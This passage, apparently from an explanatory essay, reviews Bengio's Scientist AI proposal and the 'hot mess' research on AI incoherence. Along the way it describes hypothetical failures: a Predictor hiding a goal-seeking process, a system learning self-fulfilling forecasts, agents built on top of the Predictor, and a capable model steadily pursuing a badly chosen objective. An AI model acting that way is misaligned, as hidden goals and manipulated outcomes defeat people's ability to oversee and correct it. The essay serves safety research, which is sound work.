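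A prompt is easier to separate from the model, but it depends on the model to interpret it. An instruction such as "keep the patient safe" works only if the model can identify what would endanger the patient and tends to follow the instruction. Someone who checked only the instruction would know very little about what the system would do. Barak himself warns that we don't understand the biases a model picks up from its training text, and that a forklift moving at 1,000 miles an hour could kill people without any intent to.

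### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building Scientist AI, a highly intelligent system with no goals to align. It would explain and predict without trying to bring anything about. Researchers could use it to generate hypotheses, and developers to check the actions of AI agents.

The proposal makes little sense if intelligence requires a system to have its own goals, because a superintelligent system without goals would then be a contradiction. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads to develop the system, instead treats understanding as separable from preferences about how the world turns out. It names goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system) as two of the three pillars of agency.

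*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scientist AI would work. A base model that reads many forum posts naming Sydney as the capital of Australia learns to write similar posts. Scientist AI would instead record, for each post, that somebody made this claim. It would treat whether Sydney is the capital as a separate question, and estimate the probability from all the evidence. It would also treat threats, flattery and declarations of ambition as things people wrote that need explaining. Bengio and colleagues hope this will keep the system from adopting the goals that people express in its training text.

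The central part, called the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the data and whatever the user has specified. It can answer at once or evaluate intermediate statements first. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient will react badly to a drug, and the Predictor first evaluates whether the patient has an undiagnosed liver problem. If it gives the liver problem a probability of 30%, and a bad reaction a probability of 50% with the problem and 10% without it, its answer is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%. The doctor could also inspect the intermediate statements behind that answer.

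Ordinary program code, which people can audit, would release or withhold each answer. It would use the Predictor's estimates of how likely a specified harm is in each case. The code would withhold the answer if releasing it raised the odds of harm by more than a set threshold. For example, if the probability of harm were 0.1% with the answer withheld and 1% with it released, releasing it would raise the odds about tenfold.

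The most important restriction is on training. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. If developers rewarded a system whenever its published forecasts came true, it might learn to make forecasts that caused their own success. Scientist AI would train on a fixed set of data, and developers could not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after it answered. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. The system could still predict the effects of its answers, but training would give it no reason to prefer one effect to another.

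They also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all the Predictors that could arise from random starting values are grouped by training error, R is the highest proportion of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that proportion. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

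The limit is reassuring only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but do not measure them. They expect R to be small because serious harm would require a Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward harmful effects. But randomly chosen Predictors are almost all useless, so nobody can collect enough accurate ones by random sampling to see how many are dangerous. Training might also favour an internal process that makes a Predictor accurate but happens to pursue a goal.

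Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden goal-seeking process would have to either appear in the system's stated reasons or make its answers wrong in a coordinated pattern, and training penalises wrong answers. They acknowledge that some of what the system represents internally might be impossible to put into words, so its explanations might be incomplete.

People could also reintroduce agency through how they use the system. A program could repeatedly query the Predictor for the action most likely to achieve some outcome, and then take that action. The program and the Predictor would then be the same kind of pair as the fraudulent program and its language model. The safety argument doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the Predictor, deliberate misuse, or groups of interacting Predictors. According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero is now researching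 such agentic extensions. The code that blocks harmful answers could make these agents safer, but the mathematical result doesn't show how much.

As of July 2026, Scientist AI was a detailed design rather than a finished system. Bengio and colleagues had specified what converting ordinary text into claims and facts must achieve, but had not supplied a complete method for doing it. That month, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by the chip company NVIDIA to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

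### Intelligence and coherence

A system that has goals might still pursue them too inconsistently to take control of anything. In a 2023 post titled *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent, meaning that their behaviour is less consistent with pursuing any single set of goals. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. If it is true, an advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to carry out a long campaign against humanity.

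He tested the idea by asking people for their opinions. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, living creatures, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Nobody ranked it by both, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

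This was a small survey of Sohl-Dickstein's acquaintances, all with doctorates or working towards them. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood "coherence" differently. Sohl-Dickstein suggests another explanation, that we mistake the plans of intelligent creatures for inconsistency because we find those plans harder to understand. A commenter objects that his concept of coherence favours simple reactions to a stimulus, since he gives a thermostat as an example of extreme coherence.

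Sohl-Dickstein's survey depends on defining intelligence as ability. He told the judges to rank intelligence without considering how effectively an entity used it. If intelligence meant success at achieving goals, a system that constantly undermined its own efforts would rank lower on intelligence as well as coherence.

Lower coherence also doesn't necessarily make a system less dangerous. Humans may be less coherent than nematode worms, but they are much more dangerous to other species. Sohl-Dickstein estimates a system's effectiveness by multiplying its total ability by the share of that ability it applies coherently. A hypothetical system with an ability of 1,000 and a coherent share of 30% would have an effectiveness of 300, compared with 80 for a system with an ability of 100 and a coherent share of 80%.

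Sohl-Dickstein and others later measured a related property in language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that says 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have a mean squared error of 16. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

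Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, although harder questions usually take longer. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones had noticeably higher error-incoherence than shorter ones but similar accuracy.

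Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell faster.

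In tests with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 answers divided the variance by roughly the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. For example, if squared bias and variance both started at 0.2, error-incoherence would be 50%. Averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence to 20%. A system acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

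The pseudonymous writer RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with whether a model pursues goals. A model that almost never made mistakes would still count as highly incoherent if its few mistakes varied. RobertM also points out that larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent in four of the five groups of questions. One of the researchers agreed in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that the experiments measured only how consistent errors are across repeated attempts. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what this implied about alignment.

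The criticism is sound, because a system's errors can vary while its goal stays the same. Suppose two children take a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and both want only to leave the room. One always ticks the first box, so her answers never vary and her error-incoherence is 0. The other ticks boxes at random. On one of the measures that Hägele and colleagues used, half her error comes from variance, so her error-incoherence is 50%. Their scores differ because they fill in the form differently, although they have the same goal.

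The experiments provide evidence that models became less consistent over long tasks, which would make a long, complicated plan harder to carry out. But the models tested are now several generations old, and Hägele and colleagues warn that their tests had clear right answers. If developers trained a capable model on a badly chosen objective, it might become more consistent and better at meeting that objective as it improved, and so consistently pursue the wrong thing.
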